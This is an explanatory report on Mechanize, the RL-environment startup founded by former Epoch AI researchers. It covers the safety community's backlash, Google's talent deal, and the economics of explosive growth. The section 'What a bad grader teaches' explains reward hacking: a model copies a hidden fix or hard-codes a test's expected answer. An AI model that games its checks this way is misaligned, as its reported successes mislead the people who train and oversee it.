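# The founding of Mechanize by Epoch AI researchers, and what it means for trust in AI forecasting

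## What happened when three Epoch AI researchers founded Mechanize?

Mechanize is a San Francisco company that builds simulated workplaces in which AI models practise office jobs, beginning with programming. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced it on 17 April 2025. All three came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress and tries to forecast it. The founders' stated aim was to automate the whole economy. Within days, some people who had admired Epoch's research said publicly that they were dismayed. By August 2026, Google was in talks over a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026). Business Insider reported in September that the hiring deal was complete, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026).

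### Epoch AI before the split

Epoch began as a spare-time project. Jaime Sevilla, a Spanish researcher with degrees in mathematics and computer engineering, started a doctorate in AI at the University of Aberdeen in 2020 and noticed that nobody was systematically tracking the field's growth. Henshall (2024), in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, describes how Sevilla and a friend, Pablo Villalobos, went through hundreds of papers and recorded how much computing power and data went into each important model. Volunteers joined them, and early in 2022 the group published its findings on more than 100 models. The response was good enough that in April Sevilla sought donors and turned the project into an organisation. Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* lists seven founding members, with Sevilla as director and Besiroglu as associate director.

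Much of what Epoch publishes is trend research, which measures how the inputs and results of AI development (computing power, data, spending, test scores) change over time. Examples include the 2022 paper and a recent finding in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* that the computing power in the TPUs (Google's AI chips) shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of the year. These figures describe what has already happened, but Epoch often has to estimate them because companies keep the real ones private, and the estimates can be wrong.

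Relying on a capability forecast, a dated or probabilistic prediction of what AI systems will be able to do, takes more trust than relying on a measured trend. One Epoch model estimated a 50% chance that AI able to change society as much as the industrial revolution did would exist by 2033. Sevilla told Henshall that Epoch's own staff put the same event anywhere from a decade to a century away, even though they work from the same database. The founders meant measurement and forecasting to inform each other, with measured trends supplying the numbers for the forecasting models.

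Some of Epoch's best-known work falls in between. In 2024 its researchers studied whether power supply, chip production, data or communication delays would stop companies from training ever larger models. They concluded that growth could probably continue until 2030, which would mean 10,000 times as much computing power per training run, about the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. This forecast is about an input, computing power. Governments can use it to plan electricity grids, and companies can use it to decide how many data centres to build.

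Epoch also makes benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. The most famous is FrontierMath, which came out in 2024 with over a hundred very hard mathematics problems. Epoch assembled the problems with more than 70 mathematicians, and OpenAI paid for them.

By the time of the split this work had an influential readership. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* gives 229,000 active website users for the year and names the heads of Microsoft and Google, Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai, among those who had cited its data. The Dutch government cited Epoch in its policy paper on generative AI. Both the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI set stricter rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and Lennart Heim, then at the RAND think tank, told Henshall that Epoch's database had been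 invaluable to the people working on such rules. (Heim was one of Epoch's seven founders, so this is not disinterested praise.)

Most of Epoch AI's money came from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on AI safety, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its first grant to Epoch AI, in June 2022, was $1.96 million. AI companies and governments also paid for particular projects, and Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the British government among these funders.

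Besiroglu was the most senior of the three founders. Before Epoch he had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's survival. He had also led strategy at Metaculus, a website where people post forecasts and are scored on them, advised the British government, and done research at MIT. Erdil and Barnett were researchers at Epoch and had debated each other on its podcast. Sevilla stayed on as Epoch's director, and Epoch AI's *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* still lists him first among its staff in 2026. Three people signed the Mechanize announcement, but Sevilla later wrote in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Besiroglu "and three other employees" had left to create the company, which makes four.

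### The launch

In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) promised "virtual work environments, benchmarks, and training data" that would enable the full automation of the economy, meaning that AI and robots could do every job that people are now paid to do. Their method was to simulate jobs in software, including long tasks with no clear test of success, coordination with colleagues, and interruptions that force a change of plan. A model works inside the simulation and learns from the grade it gets. This set-up is called a reinforcement learning (RL) environment.

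The founders started there because they believed the failings of existing AI models put most of AI's economic value out of reach. Models in April 2025 were unreliable, lost track of long tasks and could not carry out plans without "going off the rails". The founders bet that the value lay in ordinary work rather than in "geniuses in a data center". That phrase echoes one that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had used for a future in which AI matters mainly because it does brilliant research.

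Most news stories picked up the founders' figures for total wages, which are about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. The founders called this market potential "absurdly large". The figures are a fair measure of what is at stake for workers but a poor guide to what any company could earn, since competition between suppliers of AI labour would presumably push its price far below today's wages. The founders also expected explosive growth, which in this debate usually means an economy growing by 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent world rate. They wrote that they wanted to bring it about "as soon as possible".

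The backers were well known in technology circles. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, copied the launch text into *You Better Mechanize*, and his copy names:

- Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and the investor Daniel Gross
- Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe
- Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers
- Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist
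- Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic
- Marcus Abramovitch

The version now on Mechanize's website is the same except that it no longer includes Dean's name. Friedman already knew the founders' earlier work. A few months before, Epoch had published his praise of its surveys as the best-researched in the industry.

On X, Besiroglu stated the aim even more bluntly than the joint text had, writing that the company would enable "the full automation of all work" (quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for 'Automation of All Work'*). Epoch's own account reposted the announcement and wished the founders luck. Some readers took this ordinary courtesy to departing colleagues for an endorsement, and the timing made that reading more plausible. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Barnett had already left Epoch, while Besiroglu and Erdil were going to stay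 for "another month or so". During that time, two founders of a company that meant to supply AI developers also worked for an organisation that measured those developers' progress.

### Why it caused such anger

Most of the anger came from the AI safety community, the researchers, funders and organisations mainly concerned with preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. Many of its members fear that companies will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them. Others worry more that people will gradually lose influence as AI takes over the work that gives them bargaining power. Both groups want more time to prepare, so they see acceleration (making more capable AI arrive earlier) as a harm in itself. Epoch's research was useful to them because it helped them estimate how much time they had. But a company that trains AI to work alone for long stretches could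 shorten that time. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that autonomy looked like the slowest part of human-level AI to arrive, and that Mechanize "pushes directly towards that".

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, overlaps with this community. It has been a large source of money for AI safety, above all through Open Philanthropy. Epoch introduced itself to effective altruists in 2022 by posting *Announcing Epoch* on their forum, and it went back there to raise money and recruit staff. Donors who give on this principle care about what their money ends up causing, and a grant may do more harm than good if the grantee's staff later use the skills and reputation it paid for to hasten what the donor fears. The writer Ben Landau-Taylor turned this into a joke about a neighbour whose safety nonprofits keep getting eaten by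 AI startups, and who goes back to Open Philanthropy each time for another one.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, gave the harshest reply, telling Besiroglu, "You are a traitor." Others were more sad than furious. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, expressed "huge respect" for the founders' work at Epoch but called the company another entrant in the race to human-level AI and a likely loss for most people. Jan Kulveit, a safety researcher, compared automating the economy without a plan for dealing with human disempowerment to building superintelligence without a plan for controlling it.

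Some people defended Mechanize, or at least objected to it less. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, wanted more effort to go into specialised AI and less into general superintelligence, and at first saw Mechanize as a step in that direction. Ngo replied that he had rarely heard a company pitch anything less specialised. Ngo's view fits the announcement better. An AI that handles long, vague tasks and coordinates with colleagues would be useful in nearly every job, which is why the founders wanted to build it.

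Tao Lin, who had talked with all three founders over several years, did not feel betrayed. Lin wrote that the founders had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to acceleration. In an exchange with Ngo, Besiroglu similarly disputed that the founders had ever belonged to the safety community. Ngo replied that they had benefited from it enough for the criticism to stand.

The press told a simpler story. TechCrunch covered the launch on 19 April, and Fortune followed four days later with the piece by Dyos, who called Epoch an "industry watchdog". That description implied that the founders had gone from protecting the public to replacing its workers. Epoch describes itself differently. It says it takes no side on whether AI progress is good and informs AI developers along with everyone else. Besiroglu told reporters that the company's immediate focus was white-collar work,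 and that even if wages fell, people would have other income, such as rents, dividends and welfare payments. The founders did not become more guarded after the bad press. In June, Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) repeated Besiroglu's words from the New York Times that the founders wanted a fully automated economy and wanted to "make that happen as fast as possible".

Epoch kept its audience. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI (2026) reported 987,000 active website users, more than four times the 2024 figure. It also printed a comment from Abigail Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI that "all camps" trusted Epoch, at least in federal policy circles in Washington. Epoch chose which comments to print, so this is weak evidence about its critics, but it suggests that the quarrel stayed mostly among people who already cared about AI safety.

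### Three disputes in one

The people arguing in April 2025 often ran three disputes together, sometimes in a single post.

One question is whether the company does harm. Mowshowitz thought this depended largely on when superintelligence arrives. The founders did not expect it until about 2045, and if they are right, better automation in the meantime mostly means more useful tools. If it is much closer, the same work leaves less time to prepare. Any harm also depends on how much difference Mechanize makes compared with what would have happened without it. Aguirre remarked that many of the biggest companies on Earth were already pursuing the same goal. He meant this as a criticism, but it also implies that one small startup may not change very much.

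Whether anyone betrayed others' trust depends on what the founders and Epoch told funders and colleagues, and when, rather than on whether the company is harmful. Lin said of the founders that "we were allies in one context, but no longer", yet he saw no betrayal.

The remaining dispute is over whether Epoch's research itself sped up AI capabilities, and it would exist even if all three founders had stayed at Epoch. One X user took the launch as near-confirmation that the research had been "directly feeding into frontier capability work" all along. The launch cannot confirm that, because people can change jobs even if their old work did not serve their new employer's aims. But Ngo had already raised the worry in December 2024, four months before Mechanize was announced, warning that safety researchers who publish tests of dangerous abilities and raise awareness of them inside AI companies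 are doing much the same thing as someone who wants those abilities to arrive sooner.

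## What does Mechanize sell, and has it sped up AI?

Mechanize sells RL environments, mostly programming tasks, to the companies that train the most advanced AI models. It has probably sped up AI a little, by less than a day per year on a rough estimate. That figure depends on how easily other suppliers could have done the same work, and the companies involved keep most of the relevant facts secret.

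### How an RL environment works

Mechanize sells environments to AI labs, which do the training themselves, according to its website. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for Epoch's newsletter, describe several kinds of environment. The simplest to follow is a bug fix. For example, an online shop might charge the wrong total whenever a customer uses a discount code.

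1. The model receives a prompt, such as "Orders with a discount code show the wrong total. Find the cause and fix it."
2. It also gets a working codebase. This is a full copy of the shop's program, frozen just before a human programmer fixed the bug, on an isolated computer with the usual programming tools.
3. The model acts. It searches the files, reads the part that adds up an order, finds that the program subtracts the discount twice, deletes a line and runs the program again.
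4. When the model stops, the grader runs a set of tests. Some of them failed before and should now pass: a $100 order with a 10% code should come to $90. Others passed before and should still pass, which catches a model that repairs discounts but breaks refunds.
5. The grader turns the results into a reward, for instance 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails.
6. The lab's training software uses the reward to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves.

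The last step works by comparing many attempts at the same task. If the model succeeds in four of 64 attempts, the average reward is 4/64, or 0.0625. In a simple version of the method, each success counts as 1 − 0.0625 = +0.9375 and each failure as −0.0625. Training makes the actions in the four successful attempts more likely and those in the other 60 slightly less likely. If all 64 attempts fail, or all 64 succeed, every attempt's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

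A task is only useful while it is hard but possible for the model. Several of the people Barber and Denain spoke to wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Once a model solves a task about 70% of the time, a lab might replace it with harder ones. Environments become less useful as models improve, so labs have to keep making or buying new ones.

### What a bad grader teaches

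The reward is the training software's only measure of success, so training makes any behavior that earns it more likely, whether or not the lab wanted that behavior.

In the discount example, the project's saved history may still contain a later version with the human programmer's fix. A model that copies it will pass every test. After enough rounds of this, the model gets better at finding hidden answers instead of fixing bugs. Tests that cover too few cases cause a similar problem. If the only test is a $100 order with a 10% code, the model can add a line that returns 90 for that order without fixing the bug. Researchers call these shortcuts reward hacking. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently ranked resistance to it first among the qualities of a good environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

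A grader can also reject correct work. *Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026) cites an OpenAI analysis of some of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, which found that nearly 60% of the problems analyzed had tests that would reject correct solutions. For example, a test might look for a function with a particular name that the prompt never mentioned, so the model could pass only by guessing what the test's author had in mind. Yang and colleagues point out that guessing someone's intent is an important ability, but a different one from being able to do the task.

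Mistakes like these are expensive. Most tasks cost a lab between $200 and $2,000, and a very complex programming task occasionally costs $20,000. Mechanize has estimated that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing power to train on each task. By that estimate, a broken $200 task wastes computing power worth twelve times its price. Mechanize therefore argues that labs should buy fewer tasks and pay more for good ones. It has a financial interest in this argument because it sells expensive tasks, but others in the trade offer some support for it. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader hard to cheat, and others said that their main difficulty was keeping quality up while producing more tasks.

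### GBA Eval

Mechanize keeps its commercial work confidential. The best public indication of it is GBA Eval, a benchmark that the company released on 2 May 2026 and that Yang and colleagues call analogous to what it makes for labs. An AI model has to write a Game Boy Advance emulator, a program that imitates Nintendo's 2001 handheld console closely enough to run its software. The model starts from scratch, and its emulator must be written in the programming language Rust and run in a web browser. It has 24 hours, according to 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026).

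Mechanize chose this console because its behaviour is easy to check. The basic machine has no clock or other source of chance, so the same button presses at the same moments always produce the same pictures. The company recorded button presses that get a player through, say, the first few levels of a real game. The grader feeds them to the model's emulator and to Mesen2, an existing emulator with a reputation for accuracy, and compares every frame. At roughly 60 frames a second, five minutes of play gives about 18,000 comparisons. Epoch AI, which now tracks the scores on its former staff's benchmark, explains that the grader also checks the sound and runs programs that test particular parts of the hardware. The replayed games count for most of the score.

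This is much harder to cheat on than a single test of a discount code. A model may still get some help from memory, since Mesen2 and other emulators are open source and their code could have been in its training data.

CodeSOTA's *GBA Eval* lists scores for ten models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comes first with 53%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 49% and its Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with 44% each. GPT-5.4 scored 32%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 7% and its Gemini 3.1 Pro 1%. Three Chinese models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax M2.7, scored 1% or 0%. The list dates from the spring of 2026 and leaves out newer systems such as Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra, so it is a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

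GBA Eval is also only one task, and Yang and colleagues warn that a model's rank on it may not match its general skill at software engineering. The scores slightly support this, since Opus 4.7 did no better than its predecessor and worse than Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet. But a gap between 53% and 7% is too large to be that sort of noise, and it fits what people inside Google were saying about their own coding tools.

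### The company narrows, then Google arrives

At its launch, Mechanize promised to simulate everything people do at work. A year later, its website described automating software engineering as the current focus and all valuable work as the long-term goal. Dina says software is a practical place to start because code can be graded. A program passes or fails its tests, while nobody has an automatic test for a good business strategy. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026), an investor's survey of the market, adds that programming leaves a record of every step, so a task can be replayed thousands of times. The founders also chose software because they expected it to be one of the most valuable uses of AI.

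Mechanize says that it sells to "the leading AI labs" but does not name them. Its revenue is unknown.

The company raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation, in a round that 凤凰网 dates to April 2026. The backers included Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, and several of the original investors. If the valuation includes the new money, the founders gave up less than 2% of the company. They evidently did not need much cash, which may mean that customers were already covering most of the costs.

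Business Insider reported on 5 August that Google was discussing a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion, citing four people who knew about the talks. Google wanted a talent-and-licence deal, in which a large company hires a startup's staff and licenses its technology without buying the startup. Under the terms then being discussed, as Dina and 凤凰网 relay them, Google would hire some of the staff and take a non-exclusive licence. Mechanize would continue as a company and keep its technology, so it could go on selling to Google's competitors. Deals of this kind let a buyer avoid the competition reviews that a normal takeover would bring.

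The reported price was three times the April valuation and works out to about $43 million for each of roughly 35 staff. By comparison, Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, hired more than 20 researchers from the startup Contextual AI in May and licensed its technology for $80–90 million (Reuters, *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says*, 2026). That is about $4 million per researcher.

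Business Insider reported in September that the deal was done. Sina's summary of that story establishes the following:

- Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile shows a job at Google DeepMind since August.
- More than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly moved there too.
- Most of the group works on mid-training, a stage between a model's first training on huge amounts of text and its final tuning.
- Guive Assadi is now chief executive of Mechanize, which is expected to carry on with its other business.

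It is less clear whether the other two founders, Erdil and Barnett, went to Google. Sina writes that Mechanize lost its founding team but names only Besiroglu. It also describes the financial terms as "now public" but gives only the $1.5 billion figure from the talks, so the phrase looks like a translation error. The final price, the scope of the licence and the division of the money between staff and investors remain undisclosed. The $1.5 billion figure comes from a negotiation that was still going on, so it can't be taken as what Google paid.

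Google's likely motive is to catch up in AI coding. In April, Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) described the company's leaders as anxious about falling behind, particularly at DeepMind. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) ranks Google's coding agents below those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The move into mid-training fits that motive. Labs can save a model's successful attempts in an environment and train a later model to imitate them. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs that are behind tend to prefer this to RL because large-scale RL is hard to set up.

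### Is this narrow AI or general AI?

Whether Mechanize has sped up anything dangerous depends partly on what kind of AI its products improve. People argued about this from the first day, in posts that thezvi collected.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had welcomed Mechanize as a step towards specialised AI, did not object to automating labour tasks. He worried only about particular directions in AI development, especially when companies race each other towards them. On this view, a firm that helps businesses automate accounting or customer service does useful and fairly safe work, and may even draw effort away from the riskier directions.

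Richard Ngo saw nothing specialised in the announcement. He wrote that any definition of "narrow" that covered the skills listed there would be "so broad as to be useless" and would include the most direct routes to superintelligence. He also argued that good tests influence what AI labs work on, and that lab researchers had described the lack of such tests as a bottleneck.

Mechanize's product looked to Jan Kulveit more like a complement to raw machine intelligence than a substitute for it. A substitute would be something like a small, cheap program that processes invoices so well that a business has no reason to pay for a more powerful model. Environments would be a complement if they teach models to use office software and keep track of a long project, because models could then put their intelligence to use and each improvement in them would be worth more. That would give labs a stronger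 reason to race for more powerful models. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the product was a complement at best, and thought the training data might also make models more intelligent in general.

Since then Mechanize has concentrated on a single occupation, programming, but this does little to support Ó hÉigeartaigh's case for specialised AI. The labs that buy these environments use them to train general models, and they want skills that carry over to other work. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should "leverage common skills", and a founder complained that mathematics tasks, though easy to make, do less to improve a model's other abilities. Programming is also a large part of building AI, so a model that programs better can help its makers build the next one. Ó hÉigeartaigh may well be right to prefer specialised AI, but Mechanize is a poor example of it. The labs could measure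 how much training on these tasks improves a model at unrelated work, but they have good commercial reasons not to publish the results.

### Would one more startup make a difference?

The easiest defence of Mechanize in 2025 was that AI companies were already spending vast sums, so one more startup would make no difference. Mowshowitz, a critic of the founders, nearly conceded this, writing that he no longer worried about more money going into AI development, but cared which capabilities it paid for. This defence is separate from the founders' own argument that full automation is inevitable, because one company could still make an inevitable outcome arrive sooner.

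Many other companies also sold environments. Fleet, a startup that builds copies of programs such as Salesforce and Excel for models to practise on, went from $1 million in annualised revenue late in 2025 to more than $60 million within months, according to The Information, a technology news site. (Fleet multiplies its latest quarter's revenue by four to get this figure, so it sold about $15 million worth in those three months.) It was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $750 million, 50% more than Mechanize's in April. Older firms that used to sell mainly human-labelled data, such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, now sell environments too. Mercor also bought Deeptune, an environment builder, in July (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). The labs also build many environments themselves, partly to avoid paying a supplier's profit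 margin and partly to keep their training plans secret.

The labs have also had to replace a much bigger supplier than Mechanize. Scale AI was once one of their largest data contractors and, according to SemiAnalysis, took in more than $1.4 billion in 2024. Meta then absorbed most of it, but the market for environments still grew quickly. Scale mostly sold labelled data, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that labs can find new suppliers when they have to.

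None of this shows that the difference was zero. A rough calculation of the company's counterfactual effect, the difference it makes compared with a world where nobody founded it, needs three numbers: Mechanize's share of the supply of environments, the part of that share that rivals would have replaced, and the part of AI progress that comes from environments. Suppose that Mechanize provides 5% of the supply, that rivals would have replaced 80% of its work, and that environments drive 20% of progress. Then:

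effect = 5% × (100% − 80%) × 20% = 0.2%

By this estimate, a year of AI progress would have been 0.2% smaller without Mechanize, a difference of about 18 hours of progress. The inputs are illustrative guesses, so it helps to check how much the estimate changes with different ones.

| Case | Share of supply | Replaceable | Progress due to environments | Effect | Time gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
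| Starting point | 5% | 80% | 20% | 0.2% | 18 hours |
| Smaller supplier | 1% | 80% | 20% | 0.04% | 3.5 hours |
| Larger supplier | 15% | 80% | 20% | 0.6% | 2.2 days |
| Easier to replace | 5% | 95% | 20% | 0.05% | 4.4 hours |
| Harder to replace | 5% | 50% | 20% | 0.5% | 1.8 days |
| Environments matter less | 5% | 80% | 10% | 0.1% | 9 hours |
| Environments matter more | 5% | 80% | 50% | 0.5% | 1.8 days |
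| All three high | 15% | 50% | 50% | 3.75% | 14 days |
| All three low | 1% | 95% | 10% | 0.005% | 26 minutes |

Mechanize's share of supply is hard to determine because estimates of the market's size differ so much. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. In January 2026, Wing VC put Anthropic's spending in the tens of millions a year and expected it to grow three to five times. In a $1 billion market, a 5% share would mean sales of $50 million, or about a dozen contracts at $1 million a quarter, which would be a lot for 35 people. If the market is worth $300 million, four such contracts would give it the same share.

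Replaceability is the most important unknown. If rivals could have replaced all of Mechanize's work, the company would have had no effect, regardless of the other numbers. Lowering the replaceable share from 80% to 60% doubles the effect. Fleet's growth shows that new suppliers can expand very fast when labs want to buy. But a clone of Excel can't replace a well-made programming task, and rivals that expand quickly may struggle to maintain quality. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is not especially hard, but that managing them and checking their work is. If Mechanize's work was as careful as GBA Eval suggests, 80% may be too high. Without Mechanize, though, most of its engineers would presumably have found similar jobs at a lab or a competitor.

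Spending suggests that environments drive a small part of AI progress, but it can be a misleading measure. OpenAI expected to spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026, far more than any lab spends on environments. However, Barber and Denain call the supply of good tasks a key bottleneck and argue that extra computing power is largely wasted without it. If they are right, a few more good tasks could contribute more than their share of the budget implies, and multiplying three percentages would understate their effect.

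The calculation also leaves out Mechanize's influence on other companies. Mechanize argued in essays that cheap tasks waste computing power, and it released GBA Eval, a free demonstration of how to grade a long programming task. If labs spent more on environments because of this work, or competitors learned from it how to build better ones, then Mechanize sped up AI in ways that its share of supply doesn't measure. Nobody has good evidence of how large this effect was.

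A company can have a small effect on AI progress even if its industry has a large one. Suppose twenty suppliers together account for 20% of progress, each with 5% of the market and each 80% replaceable by the rest. Each can truthfully say it adds only 0.2%, which comes to 4% for all twenty. But if they all closed and no one took their place, progress would fall by 20%, because each company's work is replaceable only while the others keep going. So "we make almost no difference" is a fair reply to someone who accuses Mechanize alone of bringing superintelligence closer, but a weak one to someone who wants the whole industry to slow down.

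The $1.5 billion Google discussed paying reflects what Mechanize was worth to one lab that had fallen behind in a lucrative market, so it does not show that the estimate of 18 hours is too low. If catching up with Anthropic three months sooner is worth $2 billion to Google, then $1.5 billion is a good price, even if the best model in the world arrives no earlier. The deal may also have left other labs worse off, because Mechanize lost its chief executive and about a third of its staff. Overall progress would speed up if Google's recovery pushed Anthropic and OpenAI to move faster, or if Besiroglu's group achieves more with Google's computing power than it could as an outside supplier. Both are plausible, but the price is not evidence for either.

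## Why did the founders want all labour automated soon?

The founders of Mechanize expected full automation to make nearly everyone richer and healthier. They also thought AI was unlikely to turn against people, so they saw each year of delay as a loss. They made this case in papers at Epoch and in essays at Mechanize. Their economics is careful, although they wrote more confidently in the launch text than the research behind it was written. Their case for hurrying is weaker, because it depends on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and their main essay on that risk gives no probability.

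### How automation could cause explosive growth

At the recent world growth rate of about 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years. At 30%, it would double in 2.6 years. After ten years, output would be a third larger at 3% growth and almost 14 times as large at 30%.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argued in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that AI could cause growth like this by removing a limit on labour. A company can use its profits to buy more machines, but the human workforce grows slowly no matter how much anyone invests, and extra machines are less useful when nobody is free to run them. If AI could do any job, companies could make more workers the way they now make more machines. Those AI workers would produce more output, part of which would pay for still more AI workers.

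New ideas strengthen this loop. Two factories need twice as much steel as one, but they can share a design. An economy that doubles its workers and machines and also improves its designs can therefore more than double its output. Ideas get harder to find over time. Using an estimate of how fast that happens in the United States, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that growth would keep accelerating if doubling all workers and machines raised output by at least about 60%, before counting gains from better ideas.

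They also worked out a version with no new ideas at all, in which the result depends on the price of an AI worker. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if:

cost of one AI worker ≤ (share of output invested)^(10/7) × $150,000

An economy that invests 20% of its output, as Western countries often have, could pay up to about $15,000 for chips that do as much computation as a human brain. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the actual cost was also $15,000, based on chip prices and a guess at how much computation a brain does. Some estimates for the brain are ten times higher, which would raise the cost to $150,000 and require the economy to invest everything it produced. Chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, so that cost would take a little over eight years to fall to $15,000. These figures don't include the price of robots.

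Economists who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth often point to bottlenecks. If AI could do everything involved in building a house except the plumbing, houses would become cheaper, but the number of plumbers would still limit how many people could build. Erdil and Besiroglu replied by estimating how much a bottleneck would matter. If people still have to do a share f of all tasks, and AI makes the rest almost free, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ). Here ρ is a negative number that measures how badly a shortage of one task holds up the others, and a more negative ρ means tighter bottlenecks. Evidence on how easily machines replace workers in the US suggests that ρ is between about −0.1 and −1.2.

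| Tasks AI can't do | ρ | Total rise in output | Longest period over which growth would still average 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 100 times | 17½ years |
| 10% | −2 | 32 times | 13 years |
| 25% | −1 | 16 times | 10½ years |
| 25% | −2 | 8 times | 8 years |
| 50% | −2 | 2.8 times | 4 years |

Even fairly tight bottlenecks leave room for an enormous rise in output, but the rise might be slow. A hundredfold increase over 40 years is 12% a year, which would be extraordinary but not explosive. The pace matters for the founders' own scenario, because Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, expected automating remote work alone to take about 20 years. Erdil and Besiroglu conceded that long delays were possible, but thought growth would still speed up sharply near the end, because automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks. This requires AI to learn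 those tasks, including physical ones.

Land and energy seem less likely to limit growth soon. Built-up areas cover about 1.5% of the Earth's habitable land, and people use roughly a thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth from the sun. Building factories, ports and power stations fast enough may be harder. China's economy has grown by around 15% in its best years, and explosive growth would require twice that.

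After reviewing nine objections, Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth this century was about as likely as not if AI could do nearly all tasks. They considered odds below 20% unreasonably low and warned against high confidence in either direction. But Mechanize's April 2025 launch announcement called explosive growth the "likely" result of completely automating labour.

A month before Mechanize launched, Epoch AI announced a model that pointed towards faster economic growth. In *GATE* (2025), an economy spends part of its output on chips and research, which gives it more computing power. Some of that power trains better AI models, which can do more kinds of tasks. The rest runs "digital workers" that do those tasks alongside people, and the extra output pays for more chips. *GATE* reported growth of 2 to 20 times the usual 3% while automation was under way.

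The boom also came earlier than Epoch's researchers had expected. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) found that, with the model's default settings, growth can pass 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and reaches 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70%. They then made the model more cautious by assuming that investors were unsure whether full automation was possible, companies could not capture all the benefits of their research, and displaced workers never moved to new tasks. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and explosive growth arrived at around full automation.

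These results depend on generous assumptions. In GATE, enough computing power can eventually automate any task, and software without a body can replace any worker. A single planner makes all the investment decisions for everyone's benefit. By default, this planner would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025, or 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centres. The default growth rate for 2027 is 23%, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. They take the gap in investment as some evidence that the world is spending too little on AI, but admit it could just as easily mean that the model leaves out something investors can see. The model also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which would make growth faster. Epoch AI warns that GATE's numbers are much less reliable than its general lessons.

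Other forecasts are far lower. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) lists an estimate, excluding physical jobs, of 15% over about ten years, or 1.4% a year. In RAND's modelling, economies that embrace AI agents grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster than economies that limit AI to being a tool. Much of the disagreement is about how much work AI will be able to do. If it can do nearly everything people do, and cheaply, growth well beyond anything on record is a serious possibility, but the growth models cannot predict whether AI will get that far.

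### Ordinary work or "geniuses in a data center"?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett disagreed with the heads of the big AI companies, who tend to talk about science when they describe what AI will do for the world. Output per American worker grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett estimated that public and private research and development contributed about 0.4 percentage points of this, or a fifth. Around half came from more and better equipment. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so an AI that could do every job would generate most of its revenue outside research.

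They also doubted that AI would automate research first. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks an occupational survey lists for medical scientists could be done through abstract reasoning alone. The most important task on the list is following safety procedures when handling toxic materials. To do the whole job, an AI would have to use equipment, work with colleagues and keep a long project on track. By then it could do most other jobs too. This is largely why Mechanize started with ordinary office work.

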